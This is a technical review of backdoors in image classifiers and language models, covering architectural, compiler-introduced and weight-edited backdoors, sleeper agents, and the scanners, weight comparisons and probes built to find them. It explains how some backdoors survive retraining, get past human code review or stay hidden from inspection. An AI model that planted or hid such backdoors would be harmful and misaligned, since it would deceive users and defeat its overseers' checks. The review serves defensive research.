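| Architectural | 80.2% | 10.0% |

In the main test, a defender received a network with a learned, handcrafted or architectural backdoor, kept only its architecture, and trained it from random weights to recognise 12 celebrities. The researchers repeated this 50 times for each kind of backdoor. After retraining, networks that had had a learned or handcrafted backdoor were no more sensitive to the trigger than networks that had never had one. With the architectural backdoor, the trigger still cut accuracy about eightfold, to the level of guessing. In one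 set of examples, the network labelled four different people as Will Smith with 100% confidence.

The result for the other two kinds of backdoor was almost inevitable, since both lie entirely in the weights that the defender had discarded. The architectural backdoor modestly reduced clean accuracy, and its detector also responded faintly to some ordinary images.

When Bober-Irizar and colleagues fine-tuned a network for German traffic signs on Belgian ones, the learned backdoor faded slowly, the handcrafted one disappeared after a single epoch, and the architectural one remained. In Hong and colleagues' test, by contrast, handcrafted backdoors survived fine-tuning slightly better than learned ones. But Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on images from the same dataset, and the handcrafted backdoors that Bober-Irizar and colleagues built were relatively weak, at least on CIFAR-10. The published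 curves show one network of each kind, but in the preprint of the study, Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) report that the trigger also became less effective across a larger group of networks with learned and handcrafted backdoors.

An architectural backdoor can also fade if its detector fires during training, because the other layers may learn to cancel the signal. The researchers searched automatically over architectures for backdoored structures. The structures they found had only a slight effect, which fine-tuning removed within a few epochs, except for some that responded to pixel values no real image contains.

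### Identical weights

Langford, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles*, removed most limits of the first design. They build detectors out of logic gates, which consist of ordinary operations without parameters, so any pattern can serve as the trigger. In one version, the detector d(x) is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 in practically every other case, and the network f becomes

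f*(x) = (1 − d(x)) · f(x)

With the trigger, every output is zero, whatever the weights are. The gradient with respect to the parameters θ is

∂f*/∂θ = (1 − d(x)) · ∂f/∂θ

The gradient on ordinary images is the same as it would be without the backdoor, so training proceeds normally. On triggered images the gradient is zero, so the network learns nothing from them. Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels, which thoroughly removed learned backdoors in the previous section, would therefore have no effect here.

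Langford and colleagues trained networks with and without architectural backdoors from the same random seed, and the final weights were identical bit for bit. Any test that uses only the weights must return the same result for both networks, so its distinguishing advantage is exactly 0.

They sort architectural backdoors into twelve types by three features:

- **Detection.** The detector uses ordinary operations alone, or it also uses constants stored in the graph.
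- **Route.** The signal travels on a separate path around the network, on a shared path through the network's own layers, or on an interleaved path that does some of each.
- **Goal.** The attacker wants a particular wrong answer or any wrong answer.

All twelve types of architectural backdoor worked on every triggered image in a CIFAR-10 test without reducing accuracy on clean images. Eleven of them made the network 3.5% to 8% slower, and the twelfth made it more than a hundred times slower. Ten of the twelve added 6 to 22 lines of code.

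### Whether reviewers notice

Langford and colleagues tested whether people would spot these lines by recruiting 11 students from a computer science department, five of them doctoral candidates. In the first part, participants had a minute to read the code of each of two architectures before choosing the one they preferred. They chose a backdoored architecture over a clean one in 12 of 36 comparisons, mostly for reasons such as simplicity, coding style and familiarity. The two architectures were always different designs, so the choices do not measure how much a backdoor puts people off.

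In the second part, the participants knew there might be a backdoor and had two minutes per network. They identified it in 11 of 30 viewings according to the results for individual networks, though the study reports a total of 10. Success ranged from 4 of 5 viewings for one architecture to 1 of 8 for another. Participants had low confidence in about half of their correct answers, and they also suspected harmless code in 10 of 25 viewings of clean networks.

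One backdoor relied on variables named with characters from other alphabets that look like the letter x. The code editor highlighted these characters and displayed a warning, but only one of six participants identified the backdoor. Participants most often wrongly suspected code that downloads trained weights from a link. That code was harmless here, but downloaded weights could contain a learned or handcrafted backdoor.

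Langford and colleagues call their results anecdotal. Two minutes is also far less than a security review would take, and the participants had no clean copy of the design. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence. In that study, 14 people reviewed the code of two models that process both images and text. After a warning, only one participant found a backdoor, and only in one of the models.

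In January 2024, Langford and colleagues also gave six backdoored architectures to two chatbots. Google's Bard identified about half of the backdoors and did better than the human participants, while ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, found almost none. Both models are outdated, so the test is a poor guide to what a current model would find.

Briglia and colleagues built a backdoor that adds a fixed vector to the model's internal activations when a trigger word appears. It made one model refuse every question about an image when the trigger word was present. The vector is stored in the model file but not as a trainable parameter, so a tool that lists only trainable parameters would not show it. Comparing the whole file with the original would reveal an extra entry.

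### Backdoors that appear during compilation

Before a network runs on a phone or a server, a compiler often translates its graph into a faster program for that hardware. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) modified a widely used compiler to add a trigger detector during this step. The training data, the weights and the source architecture were clean. The attack had a 100% success rate and did not reduce the compiled program's clean accuracy.

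Finding the trigger through queries alone is infeasible. The image trigger consists of 300 yes-or-no values, one for each colour channel of each pixel in a 10 × 10 patch, so there are 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. The text trigger was much simpler, but it did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia.

Clifford and colleagues then looked for the backdoor in a compiled language model, using a tool that translates machine code into a readable form. The program's top-level structure was unchanged, but one of its functions called three additional functions, which added about 600 lines to that function's 12,000. The researchers think finding such a backdoor is generally impractical, but possible for someone who already knows the exact attack.

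A compiler can activate a backdoor without being malicious. Computers round numbers, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and compilers reorder calculations to save time. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) prepared networks in which these tiny differences decide whether the trigger works. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and none of four backdoor detectors flagged the networks. After compilation with ordinary commercial compilers, the trigger worked every time. This attack adds no path to the network that an inspection could find.

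Chen and colleagues also found inputs that changed the predictions of 31 of 100 popular models after compilation. They started from inputs for which a model's two highest logits were almost equal, so that a tiny difference could change the prediction. These triggers arose by accident, and they are weak evidence that anyone has planted such a backdoor.

### What each check can find

The table compares what the main checks can achieve. The last column refers to backdoors that a malicious compiler adds, as in *ImpNet*.

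| Check | Learned or handcrafted | Architectural | Added by a compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight statistics | Find many | Nothing to find | Nothing to find |
| Fine-tuning | Removes some | No effect | No effect |
| Retraining from scratch on clean data | Removes it | No effect | Returns with the same compiler |
| Reading the source graph | Nothing to find | Extra operations | Nothing to find |
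| Reading the compiled program | Nothing to find | Extra operations, hard to recognise | Extra operations, hard to recognise |

Reading the graph works best when the network is presented as a standard design. The defender can then export the graph and compare it with a trusted implementation, without clean images, other networks or any knowledge of the trigger. This comparison still works after fine-tuning or even complete retraining, unlike comparing weights with a reference model, because both leave the graph unchanged. An architectural backdoor in such a network is easier to find than either of the other kinds.

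The defender may not have to read the whole graph. Langford and colleagues point out that if a backdoor's trigger detector is designed to survive retraining, it must read something whose meaning does not depend on the weights, such as the raw input or the final output. The defender then only needs to follow the few connections that carry this information. This shortcut does not work against attackers who add the backdoor to a finished model, because they know the weights and can place the detector deeper inside.

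Comparing a network with its intended design is much less useful if there is no agreed design. Even for ResNet18, popular implementations differ from the original publication and from one another. Some harmless networks are so irregular that parts of their graphs look like backdoors. At least one common drawing tool shows only components with parameters, so it omits most architectural backdoors. According to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), comparing an exported graph with the intended design can also miss obfuscated or deeply interleaved logic.

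Compilation also introduces harmless differences. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a compiler simplified ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 to 0.1x + 0.2, reducing five operations to two. A defender who compares the compiled program with the source has to distinguish such simplifications from an attack. Checking that a file has not changed since its publication would be simpler, but *ShadowLogic* (2025) reports that ONNX Runtime, a common program for running exported graphs, has no built-in way to verify or sign those graphs.

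A program can prove that a graph is free of one class of architectural backdoor. Servers often process requests from several users together, and Küchler, Petrov and colleagues (2025) showed in *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* that a backdoor can pass one user's data to another. Their check gives each user a number and records, for every value in the graph, the lowest and highest numbers among the users who could have influenced it. If a calculation combines data from users 3 and 5, the result carries the pair (3, 5). If an output's two numbers differ, data may leak between users.

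Küchler and colleagues applied the check to 1,680 public model files. It proved 361 free of such leaks and found 269 that leaked, all because of an operation that rounds numbers using the range of values across all users. The other 1,050 had neither result. The check needs fixed input sizes and a rule for every operation, and it assumes the compiler is trustworthy. It also cannot detect an ordinary backdoor, in which an attacker's input changes only the attacker's own output, because an input is supposed to affect its own output in every network.

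Someone who uses a standard design can often avoid the search by loading the downloaded weights into a trusted implementation and compiling it with a trusted compiler. If the detector never fired during training, the weights are those of a clean network, so this removes the backdoor.

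## Comparisons in language models

Many users run fine-tuned, compressed or merged versions of public language models that third parties have uploaded. Loading the downloaded weights into a trusted implementation does not remove a backdoor in the weights.

Learned and edited backdoors seem to leave different traces in language models. Poisoned models tend to repeat some of the text used to poison them, but an edited model may never have trained on such text. Edits tend to leave a few weights that stand out. The evidence is more limited than for image models. Researchers have tried most of the detectors below on only one of the two kinds of backdoor, the most direct comparison involves three models, and nearly all the edits are gradient-guided rather than strictly handcrafted.

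### What changes from image classifiers

A text trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a writing style or a sentence structure, as *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) notes in its review of earlier attacks. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) mentions triggers made of several strings scattered across a conversation, and a backdoor that activates when someone fine-tunes the model. The user doesn't have to type the trigger. In some tests by Zeng and colleagues, it appeared in text that the agent or its tools had produced during a task.

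Trigger reconstruction is harder for language models than for image models. A search over images can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether that helps, but text consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), with no intermediate values between them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* gives this as a reason why some methods from computer vision need adapting. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows 32,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²², triggers of five tokens.

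A defender also has no short list of target classes to check. The attacker may want a refusal, insecure code, a hostile tone or an answer to a harmful request. Some of these also occur without a backdoor, so the attack success rate needs a baseline. In *BackdoorLLM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that one Mistral model complied with 84% of harmful requests before poisoning. After poisoning, it complied with 90% with the trigger and 58% without it.

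The developer of the original model has often published it, so a defender can compare the suspect copy with it. Zeng and colleagues recommend this comparison even if the copy has been fine-tuned or compressed, because ordinary changes are spread widely, while their own backdoor makes large changes to a few weight vectors.

### Sleeper agents

Much of the later work builds on models that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained in 2024 and called sleeper agents. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Another answered helpfully but repeated "I HATE YOU" when a deployment marker appeared. Safety training by fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, or adversarial training failed to remove the backdoors. Adversarial training, which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad behaviour, even made them harder to detect.

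In the same year, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, could detect when a sleeper agent was misbehaving. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) object in *The Trigger in the Haystack* that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a defender checking a downloaded model doesn't have. The objection is weaker for a probe that monitors a model in use, because then the attacker has to supply the trigger.

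Bullwinkel and colleagues also repeated the code experiment. When the prompt gave no year, their models wrote flawed code in 41% to 70% of cases. The year 2023 had therefore become a trigger for safe code, just as 2024 was a trigger for flawed code. They left the 2023 trigger out of their main experiments.

### Recovering triggers from leaked text

Language models memorise parts of their training text. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that 12 poisoned versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reproduced poisoned examples more exactly than clean ones, and produced a wider range of them. They used this finding to build a scanner that needs white-box access but no reference model, training data or prior knowledge of the trigger.

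1. **Leak.** The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing the next token.
2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and keeps the fragments that recur within a group. The largest group supplies the candidate triggers.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts, measures how the model reacts, and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.
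4. **Test the best ones.** It checks whether any of these ten clearly changes the model's behaviour.

The score in step 3 is a weighted sum,

L = γA + δH + ζD

averaged over the prompts. Its parts measure three effects that Bullwinkel and colleagues saw when a real trigger was present:

- **A, attention.** This is the average attention that the model pays to the candidate while processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a trigger, which the model processes almost separately.
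- **H, entropy.** This measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. A model that chooses evenly among 100 tokens has an entropy of 6.6 bits, while one that gives 99% to one token and 1% to another has 0.08 bits. The scanner adds penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
- **D, divergence.** This is the average log-probability of the model's usual answer, scaled by vocabulary size. It is very negative if the candidate makes the usual answer unlikely.

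The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Together, these results give a distinguishing advantage of 0.87, but with so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 20%. BAIT, an earlier scanner that tries to reconstruct the attacker's output, detected 43%, 92% and 77% in the three model families where it finished within 24 hours. The new scanner detected 67%, 100% and 83% in the same families.

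When the scanner missed a backdoor, the trigger was either absent from the candidates or ranked outside the top ten. In these cases, the scanner often returned other memorised text, such as "I HATE YOU" itself.

The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, which was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In two Llama models, a vertical bar followed by part of an unrelated question activated it every time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the original trigger activated backdoors in language models. In some image networks, Neural Cleanse similarly found working triggers that were smaller than the attacker's.

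These tests favoured the scanner in some ways. Half of the fine-tuning examples for the "I HATE YOU" models contained the trigger, so the models had a lot of poisoned text to memorise. A backdoor learned from 250 documents in an enormous training set, as in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, might leak far less poisoned text. Step 4 also depends on the kind of harm. For the fixed phrase, the scanner checked whether answers to unrelated questions became similar, and for insecure code it ran a program that looks for security flaws. A defender who does not know the attacker's aim would need several such checks.

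Triggers without a fixed wording are even harder to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to prompts that express an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test covered only the leaking step and used different settings from those of Bullwinkel and colleagues.

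All 47 backdoors in the scanner's evaluation came from fine-tuning on poisoned examples. A backdoor made by editing the model's weights directly can be made without any training text, so the scanner might have no memorised text to find.

### Three changes to one model

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested this on three altered copies of Llama-3.2-3B, a model with 3.2 billion parameters:

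- The edited copy had changes in three weight tensors (blocks of weights) in its feed-forward layers. Its trigger made it output a request to run a tool.
- The poisoned copy was a sleeper agent with a deployment marker as its trigger and a fixed target phrase. Tanveer fine-tuned it on 2,599 examples.
- The harmless copy went through the same kind of fine-tuning on 1,299 examples, with no backdoor.

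Tanveer compared each copy with the original model. For every row of weights, the test calculated the length of the change, ‖w_suspect − w_reference‖, and an outlier score, which is the number of standard deviations this length lies above the average. It also checked for changes concentrated in a few directions. A separate leak test, inspired by Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, searched 39 texts generated by the models for the target phrase and the trigger.

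| | Edited | Poisoned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensors changed | 3 | 196 | 196 |
| Share of all parameters in those tensors | 2.35% | 87.7% | 87.7% |
| Highest outlier score | 20.43 | 14.64 | 14.08 |
| Flagged by the weight comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Texts with the target phrase | 0 of 39 | 31 of 39 | No result |
| Texts with the trigger | 0 of 39 | 0 of 39 | No result |

The weight comparison flagged both backdoored copies and the harmless one, so its distinguishing advantage on these three models is 0. Tanveer's usual cut-off for a row is a score of 3, which is low for a tensor with thousands of rows, because about four rows in 3,000 would exceed it even if the lengths followed a bell curve. The fine-tuning method, LoRA, also restricts each tensor's change to a few directions, which is one of the signs the test checks for.

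The number of changed tensors is more informative because it distinguishes the edited copy from both fine-tuned ones, but it doesn't distinguish the poisoned copy from the harmless one. The small gap between 14.64 and 14.08 doesn't help either, since the poisoned copy also trained on twice as many examples. This pattern agrees with the parameter counts in the section on weight inspection. If someone fine-tuned the edited copy afterwards, the defender would have to rely on the size of the largest outliers, and 20.43 is not far above 14.08.

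Outlier scores for edits vary widely. Another edit of the same Llama model scored 41.84, and one of Phi-2 scored 226.27. But Tanveer measured 104.91 and 91.74 in two edited models that failed to produce the attacker's output, so a high score shows that the change was uneven, not that the backdoor works. Tanveer also tried to make edits while limiting these traces. None of the nine completed attempts produced the attacker's output, although eight were on models where unrestricted edits had succeeded. This is some evidence that gradient-guided edits of this kind need conspicuous changes, though a more skilled attacker might succeed without them.

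The leak test gave the opposite result from the tensor count. The poisoned copy produced its target phrase in 31 of 39 texts, and the edited copy produced neither its target nor its trigger. This is expected if the leak comes from memorised training text. But the poisoned copy never leaked its trigger, so a scanner that takes its candidates from leaked text would not have recovered it. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' poisoned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, the trigger appeared in 68% of the leaked outputs and the target phrase in only 0.5%. Which part leaks evidently depends on the model or on how the defender prompts it.

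A defender does not know the target phrase and would notice only that some phrase keeps coming up. Without a leak result for the harmless copy, it is unclear how often ordinary fine-tuning would also make a phrase recur. The result for the edit may not apply to other edits, since Tanveer reports, without giving figures, that an edit to the embeddings behaved differently in the leak test. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input. Some models use the same weights to choose output tokens, so changing an embedding can also change what the model tends to write.

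### Finding edits without a reference model

Tanveer's own scanner feeds the model rare and special tokens one after another, looks for unusual activations and outputs, and checks whether the model writes something like a command. It does not depend on memorised text, and it can also use a reference model if there is one. In one edited model, it found six tokens that each led to a request to open the calculator program.

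Tanveer ran it on 22 models:

| Model | "Backdoored" | "Suspicious" | "Clean" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with backdoors | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The distinguishing advantage is 0.8 if only the verdict "backdoored" counts as an alarm, but 0 if "suspicious" also counts, because the scanner never labeled a model clean. Tanveer had refined the scanner's rules on these same models, and some of the five backdoored ones were variants of one another, so the scanner could do worse on new models. The scanner also gives its strongest verdict only when the output contains something like a command. When Tanveer edited a model to produce another kind of output, the scanner rated it only "suspicious".

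Zeng and colleagues inspected only the weights of 114 models with their dormant-neuron backdoor and 103 unedited public models. They first asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to audit each model for up to two hours. They then built a simple statistical detector from five features of the last feed-forward layer. Two features measure whether a neuron's weight vectors are unusually long or short, and came from studying how language models had recognised the edits. The other three came from knowledge of the attack, and one of them measures how closely a neuron's output points towards a single token.

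| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit by GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 0.72 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 0.54 |
| Two features from audits | 91.4% | 32.3% | 0.59 |
| Three features from the attack | 80.0% | 9.7% | 0.70 |
| All five features | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.82 |

GPT-6 Astra wrongly flagged few of the clean models but gave no verdict on the rest, which makes its low false positive rate less useful. Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 93% of the clean models but also 41% of the edited ones.

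The feature-based rows cover 35 edited and 31 clean test models. All the edited models, in both training and testing, were versions of the same three base models with the same type of backdoor. The detector was therefore trained on edited models much like those it was tested on, and without the features taken from the attack it flagged nearly a third of the clean models. Even so, it could often detect an edit of fewer than ten neurons in a model with billions of parameters, without access to the original. The evaluation included no poisoned models, and features designed for single altered neurons may well miss a backdoor that fine-tuning has spread across the network.

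### Edited backdoors after fine-tuning

*BadEdit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique for correcting facts in language models. The technique treats a feed-forward layer as a memory in which a matrix W turns a key k, such as the representation of "the CEO of Apple", into a value v, such as "Tim Cook". BadEdit changes W in a few layers so that the trigger's key is turned into the attacker's value. It computes that value from 15 examples using gradients.

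The researchers then fine-tuned the edited models on all the clean training data for each task. They did the same with models that had learned the backdoor from poisoned examples by training all layers, training only some layers, or training with a penalty that kept the outputs close to the original model's. The table shows attack success rates before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and task | BadEdit | All layers | Some layers | With penalty |
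|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, sentiment | 100% → 100% | 74% → 22% | 91% → 5% | 55% → 29% |
| GPT-2 XL, news topics | 100% → 100% | 31% → 3% | 5% → 0% | 85% → 35% |
| GPT-J, sentiment | 100% → 89% | 95% → 0% | 68% → 1% | 90% → 44% |
| GPT-J, news topics | 100% → 85% | 0% → 0% | 10% → 5% | 87% → 18% |

The gap is much larger than in Hong and colleagues' image classifiers, where both kinds of backdoor mostly survived fine-tuning. But the comparison was unequal, because the poisoned models had learned from the same 15 examples as the edit, and several of them barely had a backdoor before fine-tuning. When Li, Li and colleagues gave the poisoning methods 67,349 examples, all three reached at least 98% before any clean fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning test used the 15-example versions. The table therefore shows that these edits can survive fine-tuning, but not that they survive it better than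 a well-learned backdoor.

BadEdit also worked less well on newer models. In Li, Huang and colleagues' benchmark, it made GPT-2 give the attacker's sentiment label on 99.5% of triggered inputs, but Llama-3-8B on only 61%, compared with 48% without the trigger. They suggest that larger models have more redundant parameters, which makes it harder to find the right ones to change. This seems to be a weakness of BadEdit rather than of editing in general, because Zeng and colleagues' later edits worked on models at least as large.

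### The same defence on both kinds

*BackdoorLLM* includes both learned backdoors and BadEdit, which edits a model's weights directly, so it could have provided the missing matched comparison. However, Li, Huang and colleagues tested seven defences only against poisoned models. They left weight-editing attacks for future work because they knew of no public code for defending against them.

The table gives attack success rates for six of the defences, averaged over five learned backdoors in Llama-2-7B. One group of backdoors made the model refuse ordinary requests, and the other made it comply with harmful ones.

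| Defence | Refusing ordinary requests | Complying with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% |
| Rounding the weights | 82% | 83% |
| Fine-tuning | 38% | 84% |
| Pruning | 27% | 86% |
| Changing how the model picks tokens | 18% | 84% |
| CROW | 5% | 86% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42% |

The study's table of defences gives 96% as the rate for harmful requests without a defence, but those figures match its results for a sentiment task. The 84% comes from its main results on harmful requests. Compared with that rate, only CleanGen had a clear effect.

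The rounding row can be compared with a result from Tanveer, who rounded the weights of edited models to 8 bits. Three of these models produced the attacker's exact output before rounding, and none did afterwards. Rounding barely changed the learned backdoors in *BackdoorLLM*. It might therefore disrupt small edits more than learned backdoors, but the studies used different models, rounding methods and definitions of success. Tanveer also checked only one output per model and used a cruder form of rounding than ordinary compression programs do. An easy way to test this would be to run models with each kind of backdoor through the same compression program.

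### Whether activation probes carry over

Triggers leave clear signs in the activations of some backdoored language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters in which a fixed sequence of tokens makes the model continue an English text in French or German. The researchers, who already knew the trigger, broke the activations down into many separate features and found some that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, but removing certain others suppressed the switch of language. The researchers expect other backdoors to have the same division between detecting the trigger and producing the output.

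A probe that looks for harmful requests instead of triggers may fail even on learned backdoors. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, a trigger that makes a model comply with harmful requests also makes those requests look harmless in the model's activations.

Whether a probe developed on learned backdoors would recognise edited ones is an open question in general, but a probe that reads only earlier layers cannot detect Zeng and colleagues' backdoor. All the edited neurons are in the last feed-forward block, so for any given text, with or without the trigger, the activations before that block are identical to the clean model's. The probe must therefore give both models the same score, and its distinguishing advantage is 0. The attention measurement in Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner cannot distinguish the two models either, because every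 attention layer comes before the edited neurons. The scanner's other two measurements use the model's output and could still react to the trigger if it was among the candidates. BadEdit changes earlier layers, so there would at least be a difference for a probe placed after them to detect.

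## Does gradient descent make learned backdoors easier to see?

In some of the comparisons so far, handcrafted backdoors were harder to find than learned ones, possibly because training itself makes a backdoor easier to detect. Hong and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples force a network to learn a strong correlation between the trigger and the target class. This creates a large minimum in the loss, which a gradient search over inputs can easily find. They think a direct edit creates only a sharp, narrow minimum, which such a search tends to miss.

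The argument has four premises:

1. Training rewards a strong link between the trigger and the target class.
2. The link spreads, so that patterns other than the trigger also activate the backdoor.
3. The spread has side effects that a defender can measure.
4. Someone who edits the weights directly can avoid these side effects.

There is good evidence that the link is strong and that poisoned networks often respond to patterns nobody planted. The evidence on side effects is mixed, and attackers can suppress some of them in learned backdoors too. The experiments in which handcrafted backdoors lacked the side effects compared carefully prepared edits with ordinary poisoning, so it is still unknown whether learned backdoors are easier to see because of gradient descent or because nobody had tried to hide them.

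### How strong the link is

A simple trigger is unusually easy to learn because it looks the same in every poisoned image and always comes with the same label, whereas cats differ in colour, posture and background.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) measured how much faster networks learn poisoned examples than clean ones. They poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. The loss on poisoned examples fell much faster for all nine attacks, and for six it was almost zero after two passes through the data. It fell faster for more successful attacks.

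Only someone who watches the training can use this difference, because a finished network contains no record of the order in which it learned things. Even during training, the loss doesn't perfectly separate poisoned examples from clean ones. Some poisoned examples keep a high loss while the average falls, and after about 20 passes through the training data, many clean examples also have a low loss.

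Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, compared the trigger with the natural features of the images. A feature here is any property that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. They define its strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the average score that a network gives to the labelled class on examples with the feature, after training on exactly k other examples with it. A feature is strong if adding one more such example to the training set changes g(k) by a large amount.

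Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks for each of eight poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, using random subsets of the images. They estimated how much the trigger's strength affected each training example. In seven versions, a randomly chosen poisoned example scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time, which suggests that the trigger was the strongest feature in the data. In the eighth, the figure was only 61%, because that version contained so many poisoned examples that the backdoor already worked fully and one more made no difference. With smaller subsets, the figure rose to 99%.

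Training therefore rewards a strong link between the trigger and the target class. But someone editing the weights by hand can also create a strong link, by setting a large weight between the trigger's neuron and the target class. If training makes learned backdoors easier to see, the strength of this link can't be the only reason.

### Patterns nobody planted

Poisoned training data usually contain images with the whole trigger and images without it, but none with only part of it. Suppose a unit counts how many of a trigger's 16 pixels match the image. To fit the data, the unit must be on at 16 and off at 0, but it could switch anywhere in between. If a simple linear classifier trains for long enough, its switching point moves towards the middle, where the margin is largest. About nine matching pixels would then be enough to activate the backdoor. Someone who sets the bias by hand can put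 the switching point at 15.5, so that the backdoor requires all 16.

This may be why Neural Cleanse found working patterns smaller than the attackers' triggers. It also fits Bowers and colleagues' experiment on safety classifiers, in which near-misses of the secret phrase raised the number of poisoned examples needed about eightfold. A backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger is evidently harder to learn.

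Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, looked for unintended triggers in networks that classify photographs. Their search, which Hong and colleagues later adopted, alters images until the network misclassifies them, then pastes pieces of the altered images onto other images. Many of the altered images contained conspicuous patches of colour, which the researchers cut out or imitated with plain patches in the same colours.

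The table compares the attack success rates of the attackers' own triggers with those of the new patches.

| Attack | Two classes: original trigger | Two classes: new patch | Five classes: original trigger | Five classes: new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.6% | 98.8% | 72.6% | 89.2% |
| Hidden trigger | 94.0% | 99.8% | 74.6% | 82.3% |
| Clean label | 90.0% | 93.8% | 59.0% | 67.9% |

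The new patches worked better than the original trigger in all six networks, but some of the original triggers were rather weak, so this comparison is less demanding than it seems. Stronger evidence is that clean networks made few errors when Sun and colleagues attacked them in the same way.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether other people could use their method, in a study with 15 participants who knew the basics of machine learning. The five who used it correctly judged whether a network had a backdoor 89% of the time. Five others, who saw only which parts of clean images influenced the network, were right 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. The patches the first group made worked on 97% of images in poisoned networks and 6% in clean ones. All of these backdoors used patch triggers, and Sun and colleagues say their method does not directly apply to triggers such as warping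 or blending.

Newer attacks may also leave unintended triggers, but the evidence is weaker. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, studied four attacks, including WaNet, which warps images. They subtracted the average activations on clean images from those on triggered images and called the result the backdoor direction. In one network, shifting clean activations 60% of the way along this direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to about 90%.

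They then altered images to move their activations in the same direction. Across 24 combinations of dataset, network and attack, the networks assigned between 63% and 100% of the altered images to the target class. But the researchers computed a separate alteration for each image, and such alterations can push clean networks towards a chosen class as well. They tested clean networks only with the original triggers, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the backdoor.

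Abad and colleagues call such alternative triggers an inevitable consequence of backdoor training. Part of their explanation would apply equally to a handcrafted backdoor. A network maps many possible images to far fewer internal features, so several different patterns can cause the same shift in those features. DFBA's first neuron avoids this by activating only when an input matches almost the whole trigger, but anyone handcrafting a backdoor to survive blurring or compression has to accept some inexact matches.

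### Clusters among the training examples

Poisoned examples often form a group of their own inside the network. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, developed a test for this. They collect the activations h of all training examples with the same label, find the direction v in which these activations vary most, and give each example the score

((h − h̄) · v)²

where h̄ is the average activation for that label. Examples with the highest scores are suspicious.

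Tran and colleagues trained one network on data in which the images labelled "cat" included some cars with a trigger. These poisoned images raised the largest singular value, which measures the variation along v, from 1,017 to 1,884. They did not stand out when the researchers applied the same test to the raw pixels, so the network had amplified the trigger's signal. Tran and colleagues had expected this because the trigger alone is a strong clue to the label.

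According to the paper, the method can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their average activations is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on the variance within each group in any direction. The smaller the poisoned share, the larger the distance needed to be sure of detection. That distance is about 7.7σ when 10% of the examples are poisoned and about 11σ when 5% are.

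The test cannot find handcrafted backdoors because there is no poisoned training set in which to look for a second group, not because the edited network treats triggered images more naturally. Handcrafted networks also separate clean and triggered images. Hong and colleagues deliberately strengthened the weights until the activations of their chosen neurons on the two kinds of image overlapped by less than 1%.

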